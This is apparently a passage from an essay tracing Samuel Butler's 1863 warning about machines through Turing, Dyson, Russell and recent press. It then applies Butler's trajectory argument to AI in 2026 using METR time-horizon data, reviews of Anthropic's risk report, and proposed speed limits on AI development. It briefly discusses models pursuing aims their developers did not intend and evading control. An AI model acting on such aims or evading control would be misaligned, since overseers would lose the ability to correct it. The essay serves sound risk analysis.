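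Turing's mother recalled that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation, lists the Book of the Machines in its bibliography, though it dates the novel to 1865. Turing also suggests building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compares this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, and hopes it will be "more expeditious" because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to mend it. Butler had said something similar in his footnote on the tobacco pipe, but Turing gives a reason for the rapid development of machines, which Butler's professor only observes.

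Turing named Butler again in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He said that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage in the way mentioned in *Erewhon*. Turing must have meant the professor's forecast, because the Erewhonians in the novel destroy the machines before any can take control.

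Turing's BBC broadcast of May 1951 is closer to Butler's line, though he does not mention Butler in the passage. He said that pigs or rats could in theory supersede mankind, but that nobody worries about this because people have lived with them for so long without their intelligence increasing much. He thought that the danger from machines was much closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Like Butler's professor, but without the comparison to saurians, Turing reasons that how clever a creature is now matters less than whether it is getting cleverer. Scholars disagree about how far Turing was joking, as they do about Butler, but Turing did believe that people could build such machines.

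George Dyson, a historian of technology, took the title of Butler's 1863 letter for his book *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997). He applied Butler's idea that machines evolve to the collective intelligence he saw developing in computer networks. The book also brought the letter new readers. According to the blog Rough Type, its author learned of the letter from Dyson's quotations long before he read it in full.

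The computer scientist Stuart Russell turned instead to the novel. His book about keeping control of advanced AI, *Human Compatible* (2019), sets out both sides of the Erewhonians' dispute over machines, including the opposing view that machines are part of the human body. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, puts Butler first among the writers who recognised AI's risk to humanity.

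Critch and Russell also tell a story that resembles the professor's best argument, his account of competition, though they do not credit him and they leave out his speculation about consciousness. In the story, companies hand their management over to software because those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, and the change is so gradual that people cannot agree when to stop it. By the time people see the harm, they depend on the companies for their basic needs.

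Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels call an ancient war against thinking machines the "Butlerian Jihad". Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* links the name to Butler's letter.

### What recent writers quote

The latest revival began in January 2025, when Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, shared Butler's 1863 letter on social media. Ars Technica ran an article on it, which Slashdot readers discussed under the headline *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*. Other outlets followed, including TechSpot, with *In 1863, one man warned us about AI*, and IFLScience. Both quote Butler's remark, from the end of the letter, that the machines are "gaining ground upon us".

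This coverage has spread a different warning, since the letter contains neither the line nor its concession about existing machines.

Writers who draw on the novel do not always choose the line either. Sci Phi Journal quotes the professor's earlier "no security" sentence, which makes the same argument about consciousness rather than danger. Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* also uses the professor's comparison with the mollusc. The Marginalian (2022) treats Butler's remarks on how fast machines develop as a forerunner of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The comparison fits the passage on shrinking watches, but Butler never gave a rate.

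Mistakes about dates and sources are common. Turing gives the wrong date for the novel, and Rough Type dates Butler's 1863 letter to 1865. Critch and Russell cite the letter as a warning "in fiction", although the novel came nine years later.

Attributing the professor's opinions to Butler is a more serious error. Singularity Weblog treats the call to destroy all machines as Butler's own conclusion and adds, "And he feared it." Even Taylor and Dorin write that by the time of *Erewhon* Butler "now feared" the evolution of machines might harm mankind, citing the professor's words as support. The Ars Technica article states that Butler "came to publicly embrace his position". He acknowledged writing the letter, but he had contradicted it in print in 1865, and in 1872 he told Darwin that the theory was absurd.

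The popular accounts also tend to miss the satire. TechSpot calls the warnings "prescient", and IFLScience credits Butler with "unnerving accuracy", although his letter discusses courtship between steam engines. According to Pessimists Archive, Butler's answer to the question of man's successor was "hostile creatures", but he predicted kind masters. Anarkiwi (2026) states that the *Matrix* and *Terminator* films "all stem from Butler". Taylor and Dorin's survey makes this hard to believe, since many writers between Butler and the films described rebellious or self-designing machines, including Karel Čapek in 1920 and Philip K. Dick in 1953.

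### The trajectory argument today

Whether Butler believed the professor has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. Applied to AI, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A safety test gives information about the model tested.
2. Developers replace their models with much more capable ones within months.
3. If a model is safe because it is not capable of serious harm, that reason for thinking AI safe weakens as capabilities grow.
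4. People may find later models harder to restrain, because they depend on them more or because the models are better at evading control.
5. People should therefore prepare to check AI before dangerous models exist, and should not wait for present ones to cause a disaster.

The best-known evidence for the second step comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

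If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). A model with a horizon of 27 hours would be followed within a year by one with a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A safety finding published about the first model at the start of that year would still be true of that model at the end, but it would be of little use for understanding the new one.

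In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks from the models it had in mid-July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which considers the danger that the models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had said. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the training. If the best models' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months over the summer, they had grown by about 85 per cent between mid-July and 20 October, when the review was published.

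The professor would not have accepted this reassurance, since he takes no comfort in what machines cannot yet do. The reviewers avoid the mistake he warns against by limiting their judgment to particular models at a particular time. They also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

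Good safeguards would give more lasting reassurance than a model's weakness, which stops protecting anyone once models become strong. A safeguard that holds against a weak model may also hold against a stronger one. Safeguards still need new tests as models improve, but the old results are at least a starting point.

There is also some evidence that people can miss the moment to act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The section concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could leave less time to check each new model.

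METR also examined how far this had gone at Anthropic by October. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", though the company had said only that it might do so imminently.

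Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The professor in *Erewhon* wanted people to watch the machines jealously, but here the public has to rely on a few reviewers who may not publish much of what they saw.

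### Objections

To say "I fear none of the existing machines" about the AI of 2026 concedes too much. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

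The trajectory argument survives this objection because it rests only on the claim that present harm is a poor guide to future harm, which holds whether the present harm is nil or considerable. But the objection is a reason against using the line as a slogan. As a slogan, the line encourages people to treat today's victims as a distraction from a later danger, when the same security work might help with both.

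Other critics doubt the trend, and METR's own researchers have warned about their figures. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A 10 per cent change in a doubling time of 3.6 months would put yearly growth anywhere from about eightfold to thirteenfold. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that could also alter the doubling time.

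A model with a tenfold longer time horizon is also not necessarily ten times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but it gives no reason to expect a slowdown at current task lengths.

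Forecasting from the trend is difficult even for people who know it well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's figure for November was 27 hours, close to her first guess, though the harder tasks make the two numbers difficult to compare.

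The measure covers mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year ago METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, but it now rates newer ones "borderline above the bar".

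Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, he finds that extrapolations from METR's benchmark give lengths 33 times those OpenAI records in its own work, and 41 times Google's. If both improved at the same pace, real work would trail the benchmark by only about 18 months, or five doublings, on OpenAI's figures. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because task lengths in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If this continues, safety findings will stay useful for longer than the tenfold figure suggests.

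Even then the argument would hold, though it would be less urgent. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a rate that still more than triples them in a year. To refute the argument, a critic would have to show that capabilities are levelling off, or that people can test and restrain new models as fast as companies produce them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. A hospital or a court cannot reorganise every 3.6 months. They therefore urge reform of institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

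Slow adoption is a good reason not to predict the date of a social upheaval from a chart of time horizons. The argument is weaker for uses that need little adoption. An AI company can use a new model for its own research immediately, and criminals can use new tools without anyone's approval. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously, though they do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. Slow adoption also helps only if people use the time to prepare.

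### A limit on speed

The professor wanted the more advanced machines destroyed. Members of the US Congress have proposed milder measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

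Such limits fit the line better than the professor's own remedy does, because they act on the speed of development, which is what he feared. People could keep the models they have, and evaluators would gain time to test each new one. But people would lose the benefits that faster progress might have brought, such as new medicines, and the size of those benefits is as uncertain as the danger.

Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period and be 32 times as long before the evaluators could do much. A US limit might also leave companies elsewhere free to catch up, and the professor's account of competition suggests that they would try.

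Legislators would also have to specify which measure of AI capability may grow only slowly. Time horizons are the obvious candidate, but Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, and a company could meet a limit on software tasks while its models improved at something else. The Erewhonians had similar trouble with much simpler machines, and argued for a long time over whether to ban the mangle.
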